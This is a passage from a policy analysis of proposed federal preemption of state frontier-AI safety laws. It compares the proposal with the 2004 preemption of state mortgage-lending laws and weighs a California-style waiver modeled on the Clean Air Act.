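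The bill would make licensed auditors immune, under both federal and state law, from claims over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries caused by willful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. People who lost only property could not sue the auditor at all. This immunity preempts state law separately from section 9, so the savings clause, which limits only section 9, doesn't undo it. The immunity might persuade more firms to become auditors. It would also remove one of the usual reasons for an auditor to be careful, leaving the threat of losing its license as the main one.

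Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. None of the three state laws has a counterpart. The Secretary could immediately issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to decide. If the decision came on day 40, the Secretary would have five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it repeatedly on new findings. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

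Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. CSIS reports that on June 12 the government used export controls to block non-citizens' access to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. If officials based a similar order substantially on such a risk, they would have to follow section 8 instead. So if a Secretary refused to act on such a risk, other federal agencies could not easily make up for it, and neither could states by passing new disclosure, auditing or reporting laws.

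States would keep some enforcement power. A state attorney general could opt in to receive incident and audit reports, and could then sue a developer for penalties under the federal act. The U.S. Attorney General could join that lawsuit, and if the federal government brought its own case over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait. A state would lose most of its power to make new rules on these subjects but could still sue when federal officials had not.

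The federal penalties could be higher or lower than the states', depending on how violations are counted. The federal maximum is $1 million per violation, and each day counts separately, so a developer that published its framework 30 days late could owe $30 million. In California, the same delay might count as one violation, with a maximum of $1 million. But the Future of Privacy Forum, writing about similar wording in the June draft, thought the federal penalties might be weaker in some cases because the state laws do not clearly limit a continuing violation to $1 million a day.

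### When the federal duties would begin

Section 9 has no delayed starting date, so its limits on states would apply as soon as the bill became law, while many federal duties would start later. Large developers would have a year to publish frameworks and arrange their first compliance audits. The very largest developers would have to hire a licensed auditor within a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one able to take the work. If the Under Secretary took the full 180 days allowed for writing the licensing rules and issued the first such license 180 days later, that deadline would fall about two years after the bill became law.

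If existing state laws remained enforceable, they would cover much of that interval. If courts read "new" the other way, Illinois could lose the stricter parts of its audit requirement well before any federal audit replaced them. The sponsors could avoid the problem by delaying section 9 until the matching federal duties took effect.

The bill would also let the Under Secretary raise the computing and revenue thresholds for federal coverage but not lower them. If better methods let a developer match today's frontier models with a tenth of the computing power, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could be as dangerous as one trained with 2 × 10^26 and still fall outside the federal rules. Congress would have to pass another law to cover it. States might be able to require disclosures and audits for such a model, since the bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers only frontier models,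 but they would first have to win that argument in court.

### The Senate draft and the revisions of November

The House committees did not take up the July bill before the summer recess. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of its sponsors, pressed for a September committee vote. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Subramanyam also wanted to add provisions on containing AI models, after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

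In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill of their own. According to Stan, relaying a Reuters report, the bill would require companies to design the most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. The senators still disagreed about who would run the safety tests and how much power the government should have.

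Such a duty would go further than the three state laws, which mainly require developers to explain their precautions and follow them. The draft would also override state AI laws, which makes it a ceiling. No text was available in September, so it was unclear whether the draft would displace only laws on catastrophic risk or many others as well, and whether injured people could sue a company for breaching the duty.

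On November 19 Trahan published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service's *Trahan Releases Updated FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section* (2026). Her revision and the outline of a separate proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would both make federal law a floor that states could exceed. Illinois could keep requiring stricter audits than the federal ones, and Massachusetts could pass its own bill. Much of the uncertainty over "new substantive obligations" would disappear, though courts might still have to decide whether a state rule that merely differs from the federal one counts as stronger. Companies would not get the single national standard that the July bill was meant to give them.

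Control of Congress changes in January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses. Unless Congress acts in the last weeks of 2026, supporters of a ceiling and supporters of a floor will both have to reintroduce their bills.

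## The argument from banking to frontier AI, premise by premise

Any member of the next Congress who wants to keep state AI safety laws can use the banking record to build an argument with five premises:

1. State lending laws reduced risk.
2. Federal regulators overrode those laws without putting equally strong rules in their place.
3. The lenders they freed took more risk, and competitors followed.
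4. The main federal regulator lacked the will or the information to respond.
5. Frontier AI is like mortgage lending in these four respects.

The conclusion is that overriding state AI safety laws would make a catastrophe more likely.

The premises about banking are fairly well supported if they are stated modestly. For example, the state laws probably reduced abusive loan terms, but the evidence that overriding them raised defaults is limited. The fifth premise is harder to establish because it combines four claims about AI, and a reader could accept some and reject others. If any of the four is false, overriding the state AI laws might still be a mistake, but the banking record would be weaker evidence for that.

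### Who has compared the two

No prominent author appears to have published this argument, though several have come near it. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, argues from financial history that industry bodies could help govern AI but cannot replace public oversight. He addresses how much to leave to industry, not whether the federal government should override the states. Common Dreams' *The Price of Deregulation* (2026), an opinion piece, also cites the 2008 financial crisis, but it is about a possible AI crash and weaker oversight of the banks exposed to it.

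In *From Principles to Policy*, Branch (2025) testified for the advocacy group Public Citizen before the House committee that oversees banking, an ideal audience for the mortgage comparison. But he based his warning against overriding state AI laws on social media, where he thought Congress had trusted companies' promises. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report by the Center for American Progress, a think tank, uses the Clean Air Act as its model.

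Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, cited banking law in support of a kind of preemption. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE: AI Moratorium Comment*, he opposed a broad moratorium but told congressional leaders that a robust federal AI standard should displace state rules in most areas, provided state attorneys general could enforce it. In a footnote, he quoted his 2019 remarks on privacy, which named the Dodd-Frank Act as a model for that enforcement role.

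State attorneys general have opposed federal preemption in both banking and AI. In 2004, Iowa's attorney general spoke for all fifty at a House hearing on the OCC's rules. NAAG's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025) reports that 36 of them signed a letter in November 2025 against a moratorium on state AI laws. Attorneys general have an interest in keeping their own powers, so their opposition is weak evidence that preemption is unwise in either field.

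### What disclosure laws can prevent

The state lending laws banned particular loan terms, so economists could measure how much more often national banks charged prepayment penalties after preemption exempted them from the bans. The state AI laws mainly require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. They do not set a minimum amount of testing or limit what a model may be able to do. If Congress overrode them, few dangerous practices would go from illegal to legal, so the best evidence from banking has no close counterpart in AI.

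Disclosure can still reduce risk. Suppose a developer has promised to test each new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The launch is running late, and a manager proposes skipping the test. Because that would break state law and an employee might report it, the company runs the test, finds a problem and adds safeguards. This works only if the company promised a useful test, someone can notice when it breaks the promise, and managers act on a bad result.

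In *Congress Should Do Something*, an essay republished by the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2026) gives reasons to doubt that the state laws will work this well. He points out that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a brief, general framework. California has no realistic way to demand more. Illinois requires an outside audit, but its statute refers only vaguely to accepted auditing standards and gives no agency explicit power to specify them.

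No outcome data exist for the state AI laws because they are too new. Researchers could soon check whether frameworks have become more specific, or whether companies have delayed releases after bad test results. Until they do, the claim that these laws reduce risk rests on a plausible mechanism, while several studies support the claim about lending laws.

### Whether the federal replacement is weaker

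The OCC called its 2004 rule "a strong standard" against predatory lending, yet the rule allowed several loan terms that North Carolina had banned. The AI bills therefore need the same term-by-term comparison, and they differ widely.

The premise about replacement fits the 2025 moratorium better than banking, because the moratorium would have put nothing in place of the state laws. The premise fits the June 2026 House draft only in part. The draft would have added federal audits for frontier developers, but Bullock thinks it would almost certainly have displaced unrelated protections too, including a Texas law against developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material.

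The premise mostly fails for the July bill. Its main duties for large frontier developers are stricter than those in the state laws, although there could be a gap before they take effect. The November revision would leave states free to set stricter rules, so it gives little reason to fear a repeat of 2004.

A federal rule could even reduce risk compared with the state laws. Under the June draft, the Commerce Department could have set minimum standards for the quality of safety frameworks, so it could have required more than xAI's brief one. But Bullock noticed a weakness in the draft: if an auditor found a company's precautions inadequate, the company might not have had to act.

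### Developers compete on speed

AI developers have no equivalent of a bank charter, so they cannot escape state law by switching regulators. Federal preemption would also exempt all developers at once, whereas in banking it exempted national banks first, and lenders still under state law then had to compete with them.

Compact's *A Federalist Approach to AI Policy*, by two members of the Heritage Foundation, would let developers choose their regulator. It suggests that states and the federal government offer optional "AI charters," which would give companies that met their conditions some protection from lawsuits. If xAI chartered its Grok model in Texas, California could not impose stricter rules on the subjects the charter covered. The proposal opposes a moratorium and defends state experimentation, but it would recreate the choice of regulator that critics blamed for lax regulation in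 banking. To prevent a race to the bottom, it recommends minimum federal protections.

Developers compete on speed. Suppose two companies have each promised eight weeks of safety tests. If one cuts its tests to three weeks, it can release its model five weeks earlier, which gives the other a reason to do the same. California's law restrains this a little. A company that secretly shortened its tests would violate its own framework, and one that openly changed the framework would have to publish and justify the change. If Congress removed that restraint and put nothing in its place, testing might get shorter across the industry, though nobody has measured how much the restraint matters.

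There is slight evidence against such a race. Bullock reports that xAI's competitors typically publish much fuller frameworks, so xAI, the least forthcoming company, has not yet led the others to disclose as little as it does. But the comparison covers only a few months, and a company saves far less by shortening a document than by shortening a test.

Competition among auditors may more closely resemble what happened in banking. Under Illinois's law, the AI company chooses and pays its auditor. If one firm wants three months of access to a model and another wants three weeks, the company has a reason to hire the second. Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble. A federal agency that licensed auditors could revoke a careless firm's license, so on this point the parallel with banking supports a federal rule.

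### Will and information in Washington

The OCC earned fees from the banks it supervised, and those banks could switch to another regulator, so the OCC had an incentive to keep them. An AI agency in the Commerce Department would not have that incentive. The June draft authorized $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that evaluates AI models, and developers could not have switched to a rival agency.

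The department could have a different conflict of interest, because it also promotes American industry. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study, describes a precedent in nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the technology. After serious reactor accidents, Congress gave regulation to a separate agency.

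Federal officials' willingness to act on AI is hard to predict. In July 2026 Bullock observed that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. But a month earlier, his department's export controls had in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model from the public. An agency that can change course this fast might neglect a risk for a year and then overreact to it.

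The states also had better information about mortgages than they are likely to have about frontier models, because cheated borrowers complained to local officials. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2022) argues that states see abuses sooner and react more quickly, which is plausible for both loans and consumer chatbots. Weiser wrote to Congress after meeting parents whose children had died by suicide or overdose following contact with chatbots and social media. But if a model nearly helped someone design a virus, the evidence would probably be inside the company, and residents would not know to complain.

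Fu and Phillips-Robins add that the federal government already has experts on chemical and biological weapons and can recruit technical staff more easily than a state can. This is a real difference from mortgages, which state officials could understand. It strengthens the case for a federal regulator, but that regulator could work alongside the states.

### Harm that crosses state lines

A predatory loan mostly harms the borrower and the neighborhood, so the state that regulates the loan gets most of the benefit. An AI catastrophe, however, could happen anywhere. Fu and Phillips-Robins cite an economic theory that assigns each problem to the most local government that can manage it and bears the full effects of its policies. By that test, states are well placed to regulate mortgages but poorly placed to regulate catastrophic risk.

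Suppose an audit rule costs developers $100 million a year and prevents an expected $300 million in harm, spread evenly across the US population. California has about 12% of the population, so its residents avoid $36 million in harm. If half the cost falls on companies and workers in California, they pay $50 million. A legislature that counted only the costs and benefits to Californians would reject the rule, even though it benefits the country as a whole.

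Illinois could make the opposite mistake. Suppose a bad rule costs $300 million and prevents only $100 million in harm. Illinois has about 4% of the population, so its residents would receive about $4 million of the benefit. With few developers in the state, they might bear 1% of the cost, or $3 million. Illinois would then gain $1 million by adopting a rule that costs the country a net $200 million.

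Spillovers can thus make states too lenient, which a federal floor would correct, or too strict, which a federal ceiling would correct. Excessive strictness has been a small problem so far, since the three state laws are cheap for companies of this size to follow. Leniency may be more common in the state with the most to lose. California Attorney General (2025), a letter to Congress opposing preemption, says California is home to 32 of the top 50 AI companies. The state's governor vetoed the stricter 2024 bill, though he may have had reasons other than the state's stake in the industry.

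### One state's rule and the pork case

A state AI rule can also change how companies operate outside that state. The Supreme Court considered a similar problem in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of pigs kept in very small pens, wherever the farm was. Nearly all the pork sold in California comes from other states, so most of the farmers who had to change their barns had no vote in California.

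The producers relied on the dormant Commerce Clause, the doctrine that the Constitution limits state interference with interstate trade even when Congress has passed no law. The Court held that a state law is not invalid merely because it affects business in other states. The justices disagreed about how to weigh the burden on trade against the benefit to California, and rejected the producers' suit 5 to 4.

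The decision makes it harder to argue that states have no authority over frontier models. Written for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) argues that Congress should govern the national AI market while states police harmful uses within their borders. It adds that Congress's failure to act doesn't entitle states to pass sweeping AI laws. Six justices in the pork case left room to challenge a law whose burden on trade clearly exceeds its local benefits. A state licensing system for AI models might be vulnerable to such a challenge, but a duty to publish a safety framework probably isn't.

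AI rules can reach further than the pork rule did. A farmer can keep some pigs in larger pens for the California market, but developers are unlikely to train a separate frontier model for each state. If one state required changes to the training process, customers everywhere would get the changed model. Disclosure rules have a milder effect. When a company publishes its framework for California, everyone can read it, and a second state that requires the same document adds almost no cost.

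This difference strengthens the case for preemption in one respect, because courts will not usually stop a state from influencing the national market and only Congress can. But it also means that overriding one state's good rule could remove a protection from the whole country, which was not true of North Carolina's lending law.

### Frequent defaults and rare catastrophes

Mortgage regulators can learn from defaults because there are so many. By one estimate, the override raised the default rate on one type of loan from about 7.4% to 8.7%. Among 10,000 such loans, defaults would rise from 740 to 870, an increase about five times the typical random variation.

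Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year and a bad override doubles it to 2%. The chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe then falls from 90% to 82%. Ten years without one would therefore be almost no evidence of whether the override was a mistake, and the first clear evidence might come only when a catastrophe happens.

This gives Congress a reason to be careful about removing safeguards, since it might never get a warning to restore them. The mortgage record supports this, because even plentiful data were misleading during the boom.

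But the scarcity of evidence also weakens one of the main arguments for state laws. Weinberg's *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug* argues that independent governments experimenting in parallel will explore approaches that a single regulator never would. That is a good argument for hiring tools or chatbots, where states can compare results, but two states could try different rules on catastrophic risk for a decade without learning which was better. Weinberg himself wants Congress to set a federal floor for existential safety, national security and harms that cross borders.

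Incident reports could fill part of the gap. Thefts of model weights and safeguard failures are more common than catastrophes, and regulators can learn from them. A lapse in reporting duties would therefore do more damage than one would expect from its length, because officials would lose some of the little feedback they have.

### The advocates' case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption can accept everything critics say about the OCC and still want a single federal rule for frontier models. Housing markets and borrowers differ from state to state, so there is reason to let states regulate mortgages differently. But people in Texas and New York need the same protection from an engineered virus. Developers also sell essentially the same model everywhere, and most of their costs come before the first sale. For these reasons, Fu and Phillips-Robins think the case for federal regulation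 of AI is strongest for model development, although they oppose preempting all state AI laws.

In November 2025 President Trump called for "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes, according to a Washington Legal Foundation commentary (WLF 2026). Fu and Phillips-Robins report that 41 states passed 107 AI laws in 2024, but most were narrow, so the patchwork was milder than that count implies. Twenty-two states, for instance, banned the use of AI to make sexual images of children or of people who had not consented. Only Colorado imposed broad duties on developers, and it has since replaced that law with a milder one, much as Georgia softened its lending act.

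Supporters can answer that companies also have to plan for laws that states have not yet passed. A developer choosing how to train next year's model cannot know which of 50 legislatures will add a requirement before release. Early rules can also outlast the reasons for them, as Bullock concedes.

Reason Foundation's *A moratorium on state laws targeting AI would safeguard innovation* argues that existing laws and agencies already cover AI and that it is too early to conclude AI needs different ones. That may well be right for fraud or discrimination, but it is much less convincing for a catastrophe, because a company can't pay more in damages than it is worth. If a $500 billion company causes $2 trillion in damage, its victims recover at most a quarter of their losses. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives the company too little reason to prevent the disaster.

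### Bullock's case for federal capacity

Bullock supports federal regulation of frontier AI on national security grounds, which have little to do with uniformity. He thinks AI could have extremely serious national security consequences within ten years, and possibly within two. If so, the government may have to intervene in complicated ways. In his view, only the federal government has the staff, money and constitutional role to do that. Because it cannot build the necessary expertise in a few months, he thinks it should start now.

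This is a persuasive argument for a federal regulator, but it does not by itself justify a ceiling, because an agency enforcing a floor would build up much the same expertise. Preemption would mainly be a concession made to get federal regulation passed. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) notes that Republicans would need about seven Democratic senators to pass a preemption bill in the normal way, and would probably have to offer them real federal rules in return.

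He thinks that if Congress creates federal transparency rules, they should displace only state transparency rules. He calls such one-to-one preemption "a very reasonable compromise." By that standard the June draft displaced too much, though he considered its federal provisions the best anyone had proposed.

Bullock also warns against overriding state laws first and promising federal rules later. Once states can no longer regulate, companies have less reason to accept a federal law, and Congress has less to offer them in return. Mortgage lending offers some support. McCoy and Engel note that Congress did nothing to curb predatory lending from 1995 through the subprime boom. Congress had little interest in a law even before the 2004 override, so the override cannot fully explain its inaction, but it did remove one source of pressure.

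Banking also shows that the capacity to regulate is not enough. The OCC had trained examiners and the Federal Reserve had power over every mortgage lender, but neither stopped the worst lending. Bullock accepts that the value of the June draft depended on the Commerce Department doing a decent job, but argues that even if the department began badly, the law would give later officials powers to use once they took the danger seriously.

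### The laws states would not get to pass

Bullock thinks the greatest harm of broad preemption is that it would block laws states have not yet passed. California, New York and Illinois wrote their statutes as foundations for later ones. As models become more dangerous and the danger becomes harder to deny, he expects states to pass laws that were politically impossible in 2026. The June draft would have blocked many of those laws from 2027 through 2029. The July bill's bar is narrower but has no end date.

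State lending laws developed this way. A national freeze in 2000 would have left little more than North Carolina's first attempt. After 2004, states could no longer respond to teaser-rate loans with laws that covered national banks. Studies of the override do not account for the laws states might have written, so they may understate its harm.

However, the argument depends on a forecast, and the states' record is mixed. Half of them had no anti-predatory-lending law when the OCC acted, and the most demanding state AI bills have failed. If AI became frightening enough to make state legislators act, Congress might act too.

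States have an advantage over Congress in passing new safety laws because there are so many of them. Suppose ten states each have a 15% chance of passing a useful new safety law within two years, and that their decisions are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 80%. Congress would have to be far more likely to act than any single state to match that. Real states influence one another, so the true figure would be lower. Developers worry about state laws for the same reason. If each of the ten states had a 5% chance of passing a harmful law, the chance of at least one would be about 40%, and one such law might change how companies train models everywhere.

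An expiry date would reduce the loss from preemption. Bullock suggested in 2025 that preempting narrowly defined categories of state law for two years might be acceptable, but that three years might be too long; ChatGPT had not been released three years before he wrote.

### What Congress has usually done

Fu and Phillips-Robins looked at how Congress handled earlier technologies, including aviation, nuclear power and genetically modified food. They found that when Congress overrides state law, it usually does so to prevent conflicting rules in a national industry, to stop one state from setting policy for the rest, or to use federal expertise. It seldom preempts state rules without replacing them with a federal rule.

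A federal standard that replaces state laws can be strong or weak. When states began considering many different food-labeling laws in the late 1980s, manufacturers asked Congress for a single standard. Congress wrote tough rules and let states enforce them but not change them. By contrast, Vermont passed a labeling law for genetically modified food in 2014, and less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed a far weaker federal standard that displaced it. Most experts thought these foods posed no additional risk, so the weaker rule probably did the public little harm.

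These findings show that the 2025 moratorium was unusual, but not that it would have been harmful. Legislators also cannot use this history to judge whether a particular federal AI rule is strong enough, since Vermont's law had a federal replacement too.

Fu and Phillips-Robins also cite a Supreme Court ruling that Congress cannot bar states from legislating in a field unless it also regulates the private companies involved. A carefully written AI moratorium could probably meet this requirement by giving developers a federal right to operate free of certain state rules. The Court has treated the airline deregulation statute as valid because it gave airlines such a right.

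A strong federal regulator can also disappoint supporters of preemption, because a company that wants one national rule may like that rule less than the state laws it replaces. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that critics accuse the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Food and Drug Administration of slowing innovation far more than safety requires.

### Cases chosen for their outcomes

Opponents of preemption have reason to choose the mortgage override as their example, because everyone knows a financial crisis followed it. Bailey complained that critics had used the crisis to attack a long-standing legal doctrine. He quoted New York's former governor Eliot Spitzer, who said preemption had made the federal government "a willing accomplice to the lenders." Supporters can also choose examples that favor their side. Bullock himself gives two overrides he considers sensible, the Airline Deregulation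 Act and the Internet Tax Freedom Act.

Suppose federal officials had overridden state protections 50 times, and serious harm had followed in five cases. An opponent who accurately described two of those five would still mislead an audience about the rate of harm, which was one in ten, and a supporter who described three of the successes would mislead them just as much.

This problem does not undermine the mortgage studies, because they compare lenders and places that the override affected with others that it did not. Those comparisons would be just as valid if the crisis had never happened. The problem arises when we use that one case to generalize about preemption or to make predictions about AI.

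The Carnegie survey helps somewhat because it chose its cases by subject (new technologies that Congress had dealt with). But it did not measure how much harm or benefit followed each override. It also left out banking, as one would expect, since mortgages were not a new technology and the OCC acted without a new law from Congress.

A better approach is to choose precedents by features that were visible before anyone knew the result. Airline fares are a poor match for frontier AI by that standard. Congress had decades of experience with the industry by 1978, and it removed economic controls while leaving most state aviation laws alone. The 2000 law that barred state and federal regulation of certain derivatives is a closer match for a pure moratorium, because officials gave up oversight of a fast-changing product whose failures could spread. Medical devices may be the better comparison for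 a bill with federal licensing, because states may not add their own requirements but federal regulators impose detailed ones.

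## Whether a waiver could work for state AI safety laws

Banking law had no equivalent of California's emissions waiver, but Congress could create one for AI. Congress would generally bar states from setting their own rules for frontier models, but require a federal agency to let California enforce stricter ones. Companies would face at most two standards, and California could still try new rules. Whether this would work depends on how many of the conditions that made the waiver workable for cars also hold for AI.

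### What the emissions waiver relied on

The emissions waiver depends on having a federal standard that a state can exceed. Frontier AI has no such standard yet, though the July 2026 House bill would create one. Adding a waiver to a moratorium that blocks state laws without setting a federal standard would make little sense, because almost any state rule protects the public at least as well as no federal rule. The agency would have to approve nearly every waiver request, or Congress would have to write a different test.

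Congress also limited the exception to one state by requiring that a state have adopted its own standards before a date in 1966. A similar cutoff today would admit California, New York and Illinois, so companies could face four standards, including the federal one. Carmakers learned that they could manage two standards but not more, according to Fu and Phillips-Robins. Congress could instead name only California, which acted first and has most of the leading companies. But in 1967 California's regulators had unusual expertise in smog, and no state has a comparable agency for frontier models. New York gave some rule-making power to its financial regulator, but Bullock doubts that it could regulate California software companies as precisely as the Commerce Department could.

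Other states may adopt California's car standards only if they copy them exactly. On AI, The New Republic reported that New York had already replicated California's SB 53 and that Michigan, Massachusetts and Illinois were considering similar bills. In an OpenAI post, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) welcomed this as movement toward a common baseline. Requiring exact copies would remove the remaining differences, such as New York's shorter deadline for incident reports. But two states with identical laws could still each demand their own audit, so a state that copied California's rule would also have to accept California's audits.

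Lead time is harder to transfer to AI. Carmakers plan new cars years ahead, so a slow approval process causes them little trouble. The EPA took almost 19 months to approve California's request for Advanced Clean Cars II. After a similar wait, an AI audit rule might require tests designed for AI models that companies had already replaced.

A deadline could prevent such delays. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes requiring federal evaluation of the most capable models before release, but letting a company release its model without penalty if the evaluators miss their deadline. Congress could apply the same idea to waivers, so that the state rule would take effect if the agency had not decided within 90 days.

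The agency's duty to approve a request unless it makes a specified finding would be easy to copy, since that only requires drafting. It would be harder to copy the waiver's reliance on measurable output. A laboratory can measure how many grams of nitrogen oxides a car emits per mile, but there is no equivalent unit for catastrophic risk.

### An application for audits before release

Suppose the July bill became law with a waiver clause modeled on section 209(b), and the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security decided waiver applications. Suppose California then passed a law barring large developers from releasing a new frontier model in the state until an independent auditor had tested it for dangerous capabilities and sent the state a report. The bill's own audits would occur at set intervals, so a company could release several models between audits.

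The EPA (2024) considered three criteria when it approved Advanced Clean Cars II. California's audit rule would have to meet the same criteria.

The Under Secretary would first ask whether California was arbitrary in finding that its rules are at least as protective as the federal ones. California would file a comparison of the two sets of duties, and would want evidence that audits find problems developers miss. Suppose it had run a trial in which auditors retested 20 models that companies had cleared for release, and found a serious safeguard failure in three. Developers could object that audits also create risks, because giving outsiders access makes theft of a model more likely and a delay could keep a safer model off the market. California would probably still win this point, because its finding would need only a reasonable basis.

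The application would be most likely to fail on the next criterion, whether California needs the rule to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions." The state could show that many leading developers work there, so a stolen or uncontrolled model might cause harm in California first. Opponents would answer that an engineered virus threatens Ohio just as much. The EPA used similar reasoning in 2008 to refuse the greenhouse-gas waiver. California could reply, as it successfully did in 2009, that the agency should judge its program as a whole. But the car program had an undisputed local purpose, reducing smog, and the state's frontier AI rules lack one.

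Congress could replace this criterion with one based on the other argument for California's exception in 1967, that the state should be free to try what the federal government has not. The state would then have to show that its rule tested a new safeguard and promise to publish the results. An essay in Lawfare argues that a policy experiment needs a testable hypothesis, data and analysis, and that laws without an expiry date tend to remain in force. A waiver might therefore expire after three years unless California reported how often audits had found problems that companies had missed.

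The last criterion would cover feasibility, cost and lead time. Suppose five developers each release four covered models a year, so the rule requires 20 audits. If only three firms are qualified and each can do five audits a year, five models will have no auditor. California could solve this by exempting minor updates at first. Developers would probably object more to the delay than to the fee. An audit might cost $2 million, but if it delays the release of a model that would earn $5 million a day by six weeks, it postpones $210 million in revenue. California would answer that auditors can work alongside the developer's own testers.

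California maintains that it has shown feasibility and adequate lead time for every vehicle-emissions waiver it has sought, according to Lake County News' *Federal legislators attempt to repeal California Clean Air Act waivers*. But the EPA approved the state's 1990 electric-car mandate, and the batteries weren't ready in time. A forecast of how fast a new auditing industry will grow could be just as wrong.

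### What "at least as protective" could mean

The agency could compare the state and federal rules duty by duty. That works for reporting deadlines, since 72 hours is stricter than 15 days, but not when a state is stricter on one duty and looser on another. If California required incident reports within 24 hours but audits only every two years, nobody could calculate whether the faster reports made up for the less frequent audits.

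Congress could avoid most comparisons between California's rules and the federal ones by keeping the federal duties in force and letting California only add to them. The car statute instead treats a car that meets California's standards under a waiver as meeting the federal ones, so it matters whether California's are at least as good overall. If an AI company had to obey both sets of rules, a state rule could reduce protection only through side effects, such as a greater risk of theft.

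Researchers could also try to measure how well each kind of audit works. Suppose they plant one known flaw in each of 40 test models, and auditors who follow the federal procedure find 22 of the flaws while auditors who follow California's find 31. California's procedure would be better at finding those flaws. But the flaws that cause a catastrophe may be ones nobody thought to plant, and a company might ignore what its auditor finds. Researchers can't run even this test for some risks. OpenAI says policymakers have no reliable way to measure progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development.

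With so little to measure, the result would often depend on who has the burden of proof. Section 209(b) puts that burden on a waiver's opponents, so thin evidence favors California. If Congress instead required the state to prove that its rule was more protective, the same evidence would probably lead to a refusal. The result would also depend on judges, and a Just Security analysis of the White House's preemption proposal warned that courts may interpret a new preemption test in ways legislators didn't expect.

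### Proposals for sharing authority over AI

*State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) proposes several alternatives to the failed moratorium. One, called conditional preemption, is based on section 110 of the Clean Air Act, under which states write their own plans for meeting federal air-quality standards. Federal AI law would set minimum requirements on matters such as accountability and nondiscrimination, and states could add to them, so the proposal is essentially a federal floor despite its name.

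Hung models his waivers on those in Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes that the federal government and the states run together. States can get permission to depart from some Medicaid rules to try something new, subject to later review. He suggests AI waivers for safeguards against employment discrimination and biased predictive policing. These harms are better suited to experiments than catastrophic risk is, because they are local and frequent enough for states to compare results. However, Medicaid waivers leave federal officials much more discretion than section 209(b) does, and Hung does not specify the grounds on which officials could refuse an AI waiver.

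He also proposes joint rule-making, in which the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would coordinate technical standards and states would write laws around them. This may be his most useful idea for frontier AI. If NIST defined a common test for biological-weapons risk, a state could require a better score or more frequent testing, and the test would give an agency reviewing the state's rule a basis for comparison. States could also adopt federal benchmarks voluntarily, in return for funding or legal protection for companies that comply.

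The Center for American Progress cites the Clean Air Act as a law that sets a federal baseline and lets states go further. That describes much of the act, but not its rules for new cars. The same report criticizes requiring states to get federal clearance before they act, because legislators would hesitate and a new administration could change the federal position. The report was discussing a moratorium that only the federal government could enforce, but its objections apply equally to a waiver.

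OpenAI would go further toward uniformity, in a plan it calls reverse federalism. Congress would build a federal framework on the California, New York and Illinois laws, add to it, and then preempt state laws on the same risks. The plan uses what states have learned so far but would stop them from experimenting further. As a developer, OpenAI has an interest in a single set of rules, though its plan also includes mandatory federal evaluations and yearly independent audits. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, also wants a single preemptive statute, arguing that patchworks of rules for other digital technologies were costly and confusing. A waiver would partly address that complaint, because companies would find two standards far easier to follow than fifty.

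The table compares a waiver with a plain floor and with the clauses in existing state laws that let developers meet some state duties by following an accepted federal rule.

| Question | Plain floor | Waiver modeled on section 209(b) | State clause accepting federal compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does a stricter state rule take effect? | When the state chooses | After federal approval | When the state chooses |
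| Who compares the state and federal rules? | Courts, if someone sues | A federal agency, then courts | A state agency |
| How many standards could companies face? | Up to 51 | Two | Fewer as more states accept the federal rule |
| What could a hostile administration do? | Weaken the federal minimum | Delay, refuse or try to revoke | Weaken the federal rule |

Supporters of state laws should prefer a floor, since it lets every state act without asking permission. A waiver is useful to them mainly when the realistic alternative is a ceiling. Companies might accept a waiver more readily than a floor because a waiver limits the number of standards.

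Congress and California could also combine a waiver with a clause accepting compliance with federal rules, as they have for cars. Lewis (2024) noted in a comment to the EPA on Advanced Clean Cars II that carmakers could still satisfy California's greenhouse-gas standards by meeting the EPA's. In AI, a company could meet California's reporting duty by following an accepted federal one, while California used its waiver only to require audits before release.

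### If the agency is hostile to the state

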